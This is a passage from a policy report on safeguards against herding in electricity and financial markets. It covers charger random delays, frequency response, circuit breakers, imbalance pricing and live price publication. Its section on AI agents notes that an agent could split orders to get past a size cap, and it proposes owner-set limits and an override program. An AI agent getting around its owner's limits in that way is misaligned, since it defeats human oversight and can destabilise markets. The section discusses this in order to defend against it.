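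A crash faces fewer barriers in markets that don't depend on power lines. Crypto exchanges trade around the clock with customers in many countries, which helped the forced sales of October 2025 reach many traders within a day. Rented computing has more barriers than crypto but fewer than electricity. Cloud companies divide their data centres into regions to contain failures, but customers' programs that look for replacement machines elsewhere could spread a shortage to another continent within seconds.

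## Safeguards in devices and agents

The simplest way to stop devices from all reacting at once is to make each one react at a slightly different time. British car chargers already do this by adding a random delay before they start.

### What a random delay does

Suppose a million 7 kW chargers get the cheap-rate signal at midnight. If they all start together, they add 7 GW at once. If each instead waits a random time of up to 600 seconds, about 1,670 start every second and demand rises by about 700 MW a minute. With so many chargers the randomness averages out, so the load would be very close to 3.5 GW at five past midnight and reach the full 7 GW by ten past.

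The delay therefore gives the grid operator ten minutes to respond, but it doesn't lower the peak. For that, the delay has to be long compared with the charging time. If every car charges for $T$ hours and the start times are spread evenly over $W$ hours, the highest load in gigawatts is

$$7 \times \min\left(1, \frac{T}{W}\right).$$

If each car takes two hours to charge, spreading the starts over four hours would halve the peak to 3.5 GW, and every car would still finish within a six-hour cheap period. Charging the cars in three equal groups, one after another, would cut the peak to 2.3 GW.

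National Grid ESO's *Resilient Electric Vehicle Charging* (2022), the second report from the Sygensys project, cites a forecast that British electric vehicles would draw over 200 GW in the late 2030s if they all charged at once. Without smart charging, the weekday evening peak would be at most 25 GW, because only about one vehicle in eight would be charging. A shared tariff removes much of this natural spread in charging times, and the ten-minute delay restores only a little of it.

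### The British rules

The UK government's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require chargers to apply a random delay of up to 600 seconds by default, and to be capable of delays of up to 1,800 seconds. The delay applies whenever charging would start or its power would rise or fall. The owner can cancel it each time. It doesn't apply if an equivalent delay has already been added, or if the charger is providing a fast response service.

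The UK government exempted public charge points, rapid chargers of 50 kW or more, chargers sold before 30 June 2022, private resales and simple cables that can't send or receive information. The last exemption matters because many cars have their own timers, so a car on a simple cable can start charging at exactly midnight with no delay.

In December 2025, the UK government's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* consultation proposed that, from 31 December 2027, the delay should also apply to heat pumps, storage heaters, some water heaters and home batteries sold with smart controls. Some manufacturers had read the right to cancel the delay as permission to offer a switch that turned it off permanently. The government's draft *Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026* would close this loophole by making a cancelled delay return the next time the device was used.

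The government planned to put the regulations before Parliament in the first half of 2026 and expected the changes for chargers to take effect in the fourth quarter. It is unclear whether Parliament has approved the regulations. The 2021 rule applies until the changes take effect.

Even the extended rule would miss some of the devices most likely to overshoot. It leaves out grid-scale batteries and switches off the delay when a company controls a device directly. These exemptions make sense because a battery that waits ten minutes is useless in an emergency. But a company that sends one start command to 300,000 chargers can add 2.1 GW of demand at once. The government intends to use a separate licence to require such companies to protect grid stability.

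### Does the delay work?

It is almost certain from the arithmetic that a delay makes a sudden step in demand more gradual, but there is no good measurement of its effect on the British grid. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Charging Process Evaluation* (2024) examined how companies and customers had responded to the rule. It left the effect on the grid to an interim impact evaluation, expected by 2025, and a final one, expected by 2027. No interim results appear to have been published.

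The evaluation found that manufacturers had mostly adopted the required features. In early 2023, they reported that 94% of new or updated models had all of them except the security features, up from 28% of new models in late 2022, but nobody tested these claims. In interviews, domestic customers were more likely to ignore the smart features than to override them. This helps the random delay, which works best if owners leave it alone, but the interviews don't show how often people cancel it.

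Network companies doubt that the delay will be enough as the number of cars grows. The Energy Networks Association's *Is randomised delay from smart chargers a long-term solution?* points out that many customers might override it simultaneously. National Grid ESO describes a plausible trigger, in which a warning of tight supplies or severe weather leads people to charge their cars while they still can. The override would let this hoarding happen all at once.

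### Slower starts, different hours

Devices can also increase their power gradually. If a million chargers each rose from zero to 7 kW over ten minutes, demand would again grow by 700 MW a minute. On a street with 20 chargers, this would be smoother than random delays, which might start several chargers at once. However, under the usual charging standard, a charging car can't draw less than 6 amps, or about 1.4 kW, so demand from a million cars would still jump by about 1.4 GW at the start. Adding a random delay would remove most of that jump.

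Gradual ramping doesn't change the final load. It makes swings gentler for batteries that follow the imbalance price, but Lips and Lens found that slow assets overshoot slightly more often than fast ones.

Staggered price signals lower the peak. If suppliers divided the million cars into four groups whose cheap periods began two hours apart, and each car charged for the first two hours of its period, the peak would be 1.75 GW. The cars in each group would still start together unless a delay spread out their starts. Coordination is the harder problem because suppliers compete and choose their own hours. A customer whose cheap period starts at 4 a.m. may also switch to a supplier whose cheap period starts at midnight.

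Samende and colleagues propose instead that a local network operator give each aggregator a share of the network's capacity, which would change with conditions. The operator would pay a fixed fee for each kilowatt-hour of demand within that share, plus a bonus for spreading demand more evenly. It could withhold part of the payment if the aggregator exceeded its share. They describe how to add this scheme to their British charging trial, but do not report how much it lowers the peak.

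In Australia, network operators send each charger a limit that changes with the available capacity. The Energy Networks Association suggests this more direct method as a model. Unlike a random delay, it can keep the final load within what a transformer can carry, but it depends on working communications and good local data.

### Allowing for one's own effect

A company with many batteries can avoid causing an overshoot by predicting how its own response will change the price. In the earlier Dutch example, the grid was 200 MW short and 600 MW of batteries discharged. A single owner of all 600 MW would see that 200 MW was enough. It would earn more by discharging only that much, because an overshoot would move the price against it.

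This protection weakens with several owners, as in the game with two firms and one shortage. Three companies with 200 MW each could each calculate correctly that they can cover the shortage alone, and together supply 600 MW. Responding gradually and checking the effect would help, but a company that waits may lose the revenue to a faster rival.

### When communications fail

A device can measure the grid's frequency at its own socket, so it can help in a shortage even if the internet is down. Suppose a million cars are charging at 7 kW, and each charger reduces its power steadily as the frequency falls from 49.9 to 49.5 hertz. At a frequency $f$ in that range, their combined reduction in gigawatts is

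$$R = 7 \times \frac{49.9-f}{0.4}.$$

If a power station fails and leaves the grid 1 GW short, the chargers alone would cover the loss once the frequency fell to about 49.84 hertz, when each would have cut its power by a seventh. If they all switched off completely at that frequency instead, they would turn the 1 GW shortage into a 6 GW surplus. That is why National Grid ESO recommends a smooth mandatory response. Even a smooth response can cause swings if it is too strong and the frequency is measured too slowly, for the same reason that a strong reaction to a delayed price can.

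Frequency response can't protect a street's local network from overload, because the frequency is practically the same everywhere on the grid. It also wouldn't have solved the voltage problem in Iberia, where cutting demand pushed the voltage higher. Chargers have to resume charging gradually after the frequency recovers, or they create a second disturbance.

A safe default schedule sets what a device does when it receives no instructions. UK government rules require car chargers to have default charging hours outside the weekday peaks of 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. Owners can change or remove these hours. Chargers must also be able to charge a car if they lose their connection. But if most manufacturers set charging to start at 10 p.m., the default would cause herding. National Grid ESO lists such fixed hours among the possible causes of simultaneous demand. A manufacturer could avoid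 this by giving each charger a different start time at the factory.

Devices also need instructions for when power returns. The UK government wants devices under a company's control to cancel their old schedules after a blackout and wait for new instructions, with a random delay on any demand that continues in the meantime. If communications fail but the power stays on, it wants them to carry on as before. The government proposed publishing this as voluntary guidance first and making it law from 2029. A ten-minute delay would help less than usual after a long blackout, because far more cars than normal would need charging.

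Programs that lose contact with a server also need a safe way to try again. The standard method is to wait a random time and double the maximum wait after each failure. Suppose 100,000 programs lose contact with a server that can answer 5,000 requests a second. If they all try again every second, the server receives 20 times as many requests as it can handle. If the maximum wait doubles from 2 seconds up to 32, and the retries are spread over those 32 seconds, the average falls to about 3,100 requests a second, and the server can catch up.

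Longer waits between retries help only if the extra load comes mainly from repeated requests. If new requests alone exceed the server's capacity, the server also has to reject some. A program that retries without waiting may be served sooner, as aggressive senders on the internet are.

### Who pays, and why owners opt out

| Measure | Who bears the cost | Why an owner may switch it off |
|---|---|---|
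| Random delay | Manufacturers, and owners who lose cheap minutes | The driver is in a hurry, or the high price is brief |
| Gradual ramping | Owners of fast batteries | The best price may end before the battery reaches full power |
| Staggered prices | Customers with less convenient hours | Another supplier offers better hours |
| Allowing for one's own effect | The company, for better forecasts | Rivals may take the revenue it leaves |
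| Local frequency response | Manufacturers and owners, unless the grid operator pays | The car may not be full by morning |
| Default off-peak hours | Owners who have to wait | The car is needed sooner |
| Spaced retries | The customers who wait | Faster retries may win a scarce place |

The delay costs most drivers almost nothing. A car charging at 7 kW uses 1.17 kWh in ten minutes. Moving that charging from E.ON's night rate to its ordinary rate would cost 32 pence, and the driver would pay this only if the car needed the whole cheap period to charge. A battery owner who follows the imbalance price has a much stronger reason to opt out, because ten minutes is two-thirds of a quarter-hour pricing period. A delayed battery might also respond after the shortage has passed.

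Manufacturers have higher costs, at least at first. Evaluators for the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero found that most of the manufacturers they interviewed had difficulty complying with the 2021 rules. Charger prices rose slightly when the rules began, though supply problems and inflation may also have contributed. BEAMA, which represents equipment manufacturers, has asked the government to keep the delay as short as possible. Energy UK, the energy industry's trade body, worries that consumers will pay for the stricter metering rules in the same package. Citizens Advice, a consumer charity, wants manufacturers to explain clearly how the delay and the override work. Clear explanations might also stop people from switching off a feature that costs them little.

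### Limits on AI agents

An AI agent can do damage long before a person notices a mistake, so its owner needs limits that the agent can't change. A cap on order size would have blocked the Finnish offer of 5,787 MW. The owner also needs to cap the agent's total orders and their rate, because the agent could otherwise send a hundred small orders in place of one large one, much as Knight Capital's software did.

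Limits on individual agents do little when many agents react the same way. If each of 20 agents may sell up to 50 MW and they all act on the same forecast, together they can sell 1,000 MW without breaking any limit. A tight cap also restricts an agent that could help relieve a real shortage.

The second protection is a simple, fast program that can override the AI model. A language model might choose a battery's price thresholds each morning, while the program checks every second that the data are fresh, the grid's frequency is normal and the battery isn't changing its output too quickly. The program doesn't have to wait for the model, and engineers can test it against every case they can think of.

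It is difficult to decide what the program should do when it detects a problem. In Wang and Saxena's simulated stock market, a freeze on new orders worked well, whereas selling everything after a loss made the crash far worse. Stopping is riskier in electricity, because a battery that suddenly stops discharging removes supply just when the grid may need it. Holding its output steady and then reducing it slowly would usually be safer. An emergency rule can also cause herding if thousands of batteries share it, as happened with the data centres that counted voltage dips.

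### Different models, similar decisions

Using a variety of AI models should make all the agents less likely to fail together, but only if it lowers the correlation between their errors. The average of a very large group of traders with an average correlation of $\rho$ varies as much as the average of $1/\rho$ independent traders. This is equivalent to about two independent traders at the correlation Ross and colleagues measured, five at 0.2 and 20 at 0.05.

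Buying from more suppliers may not achieve this. In the earlier trading experiments, who made a model had no significant effect on the correlation. Mixing three models helped in a crash already under way but hardly at all after a false report.

Diversity is also hard to verify. Two products with different names may run on the same model, and a supplier can replace the model overnight. Even a full list of models wouldn't show whether they react alike. A regulator could give the agents the same set of scenarios and measure how often they make the same mistakes, but it would have to repeat the test after every major update, and a rare event could still expose a shared weakness. Cost is another obstacle, because a company that chooses a less common model pays for the extra testing and may get worse results, while most of the benefit goes to others in the market.

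It may be easier to make agents act differently from one another than to find models that reason differently. Owners could give their agents different price thresholds, decision times or random numbers. Ezaki and colleagues found that random numbers helped agents running on two current models spread their requests between servers. Such differences wouldn't correct an error shared by every model, but they could stop the agents from all acting on it in the same minute. They are also much easier to check than differences in reasoning, since an inspector can measure a delay.

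## Safeguards in market rules

A market's rules bind everyone who trades there, whereas precautions inside devices work only if owners install them and leave them on. Exchanges have the most experience with circuit breakers, which halt or slow trading when a price moves too far. One such circuit breaker paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds at the bottom of its fall in May 2010.

### How US exchanges halt trading

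All US share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. If it falls 20%, trading stops for the rest of the day. A separate rule for single stocks, called limit up-limit down, was introduced in response to the 2010 crash. The SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* describes its approval in 2012. Trades in most large stocks must stay within 5% of the average price of the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds, trading in the stock stops for five minutes.

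The single-stock rule had its hardest test on 24 August 2015, when fears about the Chinese economy hit US markets. The E-mini had already dropped to its 5% limit before the stock market opened, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that the rule then halted trading 1,278 times, and that 1,058 of those halts were in 327 exchange-traded products. Most of these products are funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. Nearly half of the underlying shares on the New York Stock Exchange had not opened on time, so traders could not tell what many of the baskets were worth. The late openings can't be the whole explanation, because a large fund tracking Nasdaq shares also swung wildly even though all of those shares had opened on time.

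The rule itself caused part of the trouble. Most halts were in securities that had opened without a trade, according to an analysis the exchanges submitted to the SEC. For those securities, the rule centred the price band on the midpoint between the best buying and selling offers. Suppose a fund is worth $98, but at the open the best buyer offers $60 and the best seller asks $100. The midpoint is $80, so the rule treats a trade at $98 as a jump of more than 22% and blocks it. Since July 2016, the exchanges have used the previous day's close instead. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) adds that the exchanges had made matters worse by responding differently from one another.

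### China's four-day breaker and the magnet effect

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016 and dropped it after four trading days. According to BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, a 5% move in an index of large Chinese companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the day. On 4 January, the first halt came at about 13:13, according to CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016). Prices plunged as soon as trading resumed, and the market closed for the day shortly afterwards. On 7 January, it closed about half an hour after opening, and the regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

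Many critics blamed the magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt and so cause it. A shareholder who needs cash today has a good reason to sell early if the market may soon close. After the first Chinese halt, prices had to drop only another 2.1% to close the market for the day. In the United States, prices have to drop another 6.5% after the first halt to trigger the second, which lasts 15 minutes.

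The Chinese case fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Shanghai shares had also fallen 7.4% in one day in June 2015, before the breaker existed, according to Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016). The regulator said the breaker wasn't the main cause of the slump but had done more harm than good, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's Stock Cut-Off Trigger Gets Mixed Reviews As Market Plummets*. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen and colleagues, gives the critics some theoretical support. In its model, as described by MIT Sloan, having a breaker generally lowers share prices.

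The main evidence against the magnet effect comes from March 2020, when the US market-wide breaker halted trading four times. Researchers at the WFE, the exchanges' trade body, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noticed that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the limit, but a steep fall nearly always precedes a halt, whether or not there is a magnet effect.

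The four halts in March 2020 are a weaker test of whether traders rush to sell before a halt than their number might suggest. According to the times in *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), three of them came within six minutes of the opening, one after a single second. Traders had hardly any time to sell first, although they could see from overnight futures prices that the limit was close. The other halt, on 18 March, came after prices had fallen for two hours.

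There is better evidence that the halts did little damage. The working group, made up of exchanges and advisers from large trading firms, found that second-to-second price swings subsided soon after trading resumed. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose in the first moments, but it also found more buying of the hardest-hit stocks. The halts didn't reverse the falls, which is unsurprising, since the bad news was real. The S&P 500 closed between 5.2% and 12% down on each of the four days.

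### What a power market can halt

Electricity consumption continues when trading stops, so the harm from a halt depends on how close delivery is. A 15-minute halt at 10 a.m. does little harm to firms that need power for 6 p.m., because they can trade later. If the halt covers the last 15 minutes before trading closes, nobody can correct a late forecast error.

Batch auctions, which collect orders and match them all at once, may be a better option than a halt. Europe's intraday power auctions already work this way. In *Market microstructure design and flash crashes*, Brewer, Cvitanic and Plott (2013) simulated a market where buyers and sellers arrived at random, typically 100 of each per second, then caused a crash with one enormous sell order. Switching to batch auctions restored prices and liquidity better than halting trading or banning quick cancellations. However, the simulated traders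 never changed their behaviour in response to the rules, so the model couldn't produce a magnet effect. They also warn that batch auctions may slow the move to a new price after real news.

Belgium's grid operator, Elia, can intervene closer to the source of an overshoot. It lets firms depart from their schedules to help the grid, but it can tell them to return. This is the nearest thing in power markets to a circuit breaker for devices. Such an order would need care, because if it made 450 MW of batteries stop discharging in the same second, supply would drop by 450 MW at once.

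### Caps, floors and implausible bids

Most power markets limit the price instead of stopping trade. Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb (2026) explain in *Study on passive balancing and publication of price information*, a report for the Swedish research company Energiforsk, that a cap protects firms from ruinous bills but weakens the incentive to supply power in a shortage if it is too low. They add that a floor that is too high can encourage producers to keep running during a surplus.

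In the earlier example of ten cold stores, the food at risk was worth €1,000, so a price above that would have prevented the run. With a price cap of €800, an owner who expected a cut would lose €200 by selling, so a run would again be possible.

The Swedish operator is consulting on a lower price cap in response to more volatile imbalance prices. After the Nordic operators automated the selection of slower reserves in March 2025, the standard deviation of Swedish imbalance prices rose from €54 to €147 per MWh, according to Tolstrup and colleagues. The lowest price fell from −€1,005 to −€10,000, and the highest rose from €1,203 to €5,500.

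A lower price cap would reduce the debts from extreme prices but might not stabilise the grid. A battery set to discharge at €200 discharges at the same rate whether the price is €1,000 or €5,000. To prevent an overshoot, the cap would have to be below the prices at which most batteries respond, but then they wouldn't help in a real shortage either.

Checks on bids can stop a single firm's error before it sets a price. Nord Pool, the exchange that received the mistaken Finnish offer in 2023, already compared orders with those of previous trading days. The Norwegian Energy Regulatory Authority's *Request for information* (2023), sent on behalf of all the Nordic regulators, mentions that Nord Pool had described this check to them five months earlier. The regulators asked whether Nord Pool had spotted the offer in time and what it would change, but it is unclear what it changed.

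An effective check must be able to block an order. Even a generous limit of ten times a firm's recent maximum would have caught the Finnish offer. Some large orders are genuine, for example when a power station returns from repairs, so the exchange would have to call the trader. The exchange has less than an hour to do so between the close of bidding and the results.

The regulators also asked about collateral. A seller normally receives money, but at −€500 per MWh it owes money, and a collateral rule that assumes positive prices would not account for that debt.

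### Making a missed schedule cost enough

Germany changed its imbalance price after the shortages of June 2019, because the old link to hourly intraday prices had made it profitable to sell power that didn't exist. Bundesnetzagentur's *New regulation for the calculation of the electricity imbalance price* (2020) describes the replacement, an index based mainly on quarter-hour trades. The imbalance price goes above the index when the grid is short of power and below it when there is a surplus.

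In the earlier example, a trader who sold 10 MWh at €1,300 and delivered nothing kept €7,000. With an illustrative mark-up of 10% and an index of €1,300, the trader now pays €1,430 per MWh and loses €1,300 in total. But the index is an average, so it can be lower than the trader's sale price. If it is €1,000, the trader pays €1,100 per MWh and still keeps €2,000, so the reform narrows the loophole but does not fully close it.

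The Bundesnetzagentur hasn't published a measurement of the reform's effect, which would be hard to isolate because stricter duties for balance responsible parties had come in a few months earlier. Germany has halved the balancing reserves it sets aside since 2008 while its wind and solar capacity grew sixfold, but the reserves began falling long before 2020. Tolstrup and colleagues report that researchers mostly credit better forecasts, cooperation between the country's four grid operators and a busy intraday market for the decline.

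Finland's reform of September 2025 addressed a different mismatch, between the reserves that set the price and those that were used. Fingrid's *Change to the price determination principle in the mFRR energy market* (2025) explains that the Nordic algorithm sometimes selected reserves that were no longer appropriate by the time they were due to start. Fingrid left some of these unused, but they still counted towards the price. Suppose the algorithm selects 200 MW of reserves, the most expensive at €800 per MWh, but the shortage then shrinks and Fingrid activates only 50 MW, at up to €90 per MWh. Under the new rule, the price is €90. Before the reform it was €800, which rewarded firms for responding to a shortage that had mostly passed.

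The change should make the price a better guide to what the grid needs, but Fingrid announced it without an estimate of its effect. The new rule applies only when Finland departs from the algorithm's selection, so it couldn't have prevented all the price spikes of early 2026.

### The dispute over live prices

European law requires grid operators to publish the current imbalance within 30 minutes. Belgium goes far beyond that by publishing a price every minute, while Sweden publishes its estimates after delivery. Swedish officials have proposed moving closer to the Belgian approach.

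Belgium's record is the main argument for doing so. Until the end of 2011, Belgian firms paid or received different prices depending on whether they were short or had a surplus, and firms that had been helping in a crisis often went back to their own schedules, which made the crisis worse. In 2012 Elia switched to a single price and published more live data. Small gas-fired plants in greenhouses, about 500 MW in all, began to follow the price and provided up to 200 MW of support. Larger firms joined after their contracts changed in 2013. Tolstrup and colleagues report that imbalances returned to their 2009 level and that Elia's need for reserves stayed stable, although Belgium had 4.5 times as much wind and solar capacity in 2024 as in 2012.

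This is a before-and-after comparison, and forecasts and intraday trading were also improving, which may explain part of the result. Germany's reserves fell by half without a live price. Hebb had also presented the Belgian model for Elia in 2017, so the study isn't entirely independent.

Fast batteries have strengthened the case against live prices because they can wait until the last minutes of the quarter-hour, when the price is almost certain, and then all respond at full power. Elia is considering limits on how fast they may change their output. Publishing less wouldn't necessarily help, because large firms can estimate the imbalance themselves and only small firms would be disadvantaged. A delay can also make matters worse. In the game between two firms, late reactions made overshoots more likely. Nguyen, Van Der Holst and colleagues (2025) report in *A congestion-dependent imbalance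 pricing mechanism for regions allowing passive balancing* that a delay in the Dutch data was followed by a rapid rise in the number of quarter-hours when the grid needed reserves in both directions.

The Netherlands uses a special price rule, dual pricing, for those quarter-hours. The grid operator, TenneT, gives its reasons in its request to keep the rule, *Aanvraag voor continuering van toepassing dual pricing* (2021). Suppose the grid is 200 MW short for eight minutes and then has a surplus of 150 MW for seven. Over the whole quarter-hour it is about 9 MWh short, so a single price would keep paying batteries to discharge during the surplus. If the net imbalance is close to zero, firms on each side may also try to push it in their favour, which could make the grid swing between shortage and surplus.

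With dual pricing, a firm that is short pays the price of raising output, and a firm with a surplus receives the price of lowering it. If those prices are €300 and −€100 per MWh, a battery that discharges an unscheduled 5 MWh pays €500. Under a single price of €300 per MWh, it would earn €1,500.

Under dual pricing, however, a battery can respond correctly in the third minute of a quarter-hour and still lose money because the grid changes direction in the ninth. Some firms told TenneT that this risk discourages them from helping at all, and one said the swings TenneT feared were speculative. TenneT had no measurements to counter this, but most of the seven respondents supported the rule. TenneT tries to keep dual pricing below 10% of quarter-hours. Five-minute billing would also make the quarter-hour harder to game, but TenneT rejected it because firms would struggle to trade in such short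 periods and would take over part of TenneT's job.

Neither kind of price reflects the state of local cables. Nguyen and colleagues simulated fleets of electric cars on a real Dutch network, using a year of actual prices. With a single price, the cars' simultaneous reactions overloaded the network for about 86 hours a year. The researchers propose that the local operator forecast congestion half an hour ahead, and that firms in the affected area lose the reward for any response that would add to it. In the simulation, this cut the overloaded time by about 15%, to 73 hours a year, and the firms' profits by about 1.8%. The simulated cars had no effect on the price, so the simulation can't test whether the rule would also reduce overshoots.

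### Publishing a price that expects a reaction

A grid operator could also publish the price it expects after firms have responded. If $R(p)$ is the response to a published price $p$, and $F(R)$ is the final price after that response, an accurate price has to satisfy

$$p = F(R(p)).$$

Suppose the grid is 200 MW short and the final price would be €400 if nobody reacted. Each megawatt supplied in response lowers that price by €1, and batteries supply 1 MW for every euro of the published price. Publishing €400 brings in 400 MW, and the final price falls to zero. Publishing €200 brings in 200 MW, which ends the shortage, and the final price matches the published €200.

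*Predicting and Publishing Accurate Imbalance Prices Using Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Pavirani, Van Gompel and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to search for accurate prices to publish. A neural network forecasts the imbalance, and simulated batteries represent the firms that react to the price. Monte Carlo tree search, best known from programs that play Go and chess, then tests different prices. On Belgian data from 2023, under ideal conditions, the published prices were 20.4% more accurate than with Elia's current method. With an imperfect forecast and uncertain reactions, the improvement was 12.8%.

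If the batteries are too alike, there may be no price forecast that stays accurate once it is published. For example, if 600 MW of batteries all discharge at €150 or more, none of them respond to a forecast below €150, and the final price is €400. If the forecast is €150 or more, all 600 MW discharge and the final price is −€200. The operator would also have to predict how firms will react to a new kind of forecast, and firms may change their software once they understand it. Elia nonetheless plans to publish price forecasts, partly to prevent oscillations.

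### Control, contracts or prices

Instead of relying on prices, grid operators can control devices directly, as Australian network operators do when they send limits to chargers. They can also sign contracts with firms that promise to respond on command, as they do for balancing reserves.

| | Speed | Cost | Effect of a single fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct control** | Seconds, if communications work | Secure links to every device, and owners who accept outside control | One wrong command can move every connected device |
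| **Contracts** | Seconds to minutes, as agreed and tested | Payments for standing ready, even when nothing happens | A supplier's failure removes only its share, but a wrong order from the operator can reach all of them |
| **Published prices** | Minutes, and only if owners choose to respond | Little in advance, but overshoots use up reserves | A wrong price or a shared program can mislead everyone who follows it |

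Price signals are cheap to use because owners of small devices need no contract or technical approval, but the operator can't count on the response. For example, the Belgian greenhouses had 500 MW of generating capacity but provided at most 200 MW. Contracts give the operator a known amount of power, so Tolstrup and colleagues consider them essential for fast or critical actions. Direct control works best for a congested local grid because the operator can set a different limit for each transformer.

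Dividing the work among many firms limits the damage only if they don't share the same instructions. If ten firms each control 60 MW with their own software, a bug in one program affects 60 MW, but a faulty order or price that all ten follow affects 600 MW. The mistaken figure behind Sweden's −€10,000 price in March 2025 affected many suppliers because the algorithm used it to activate their reserves.

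Belgium uses both contracts and prices to balance its grid. Plants above 25 MW must offer all their spare flexibility to Elia, the grid operator, while owners of smaller plants may do the same or respond to the published price. Elia is developing a tool that predicts how much these owners will adjust on their own, so that it doesn't order reserves for a shortage they are about to fix.
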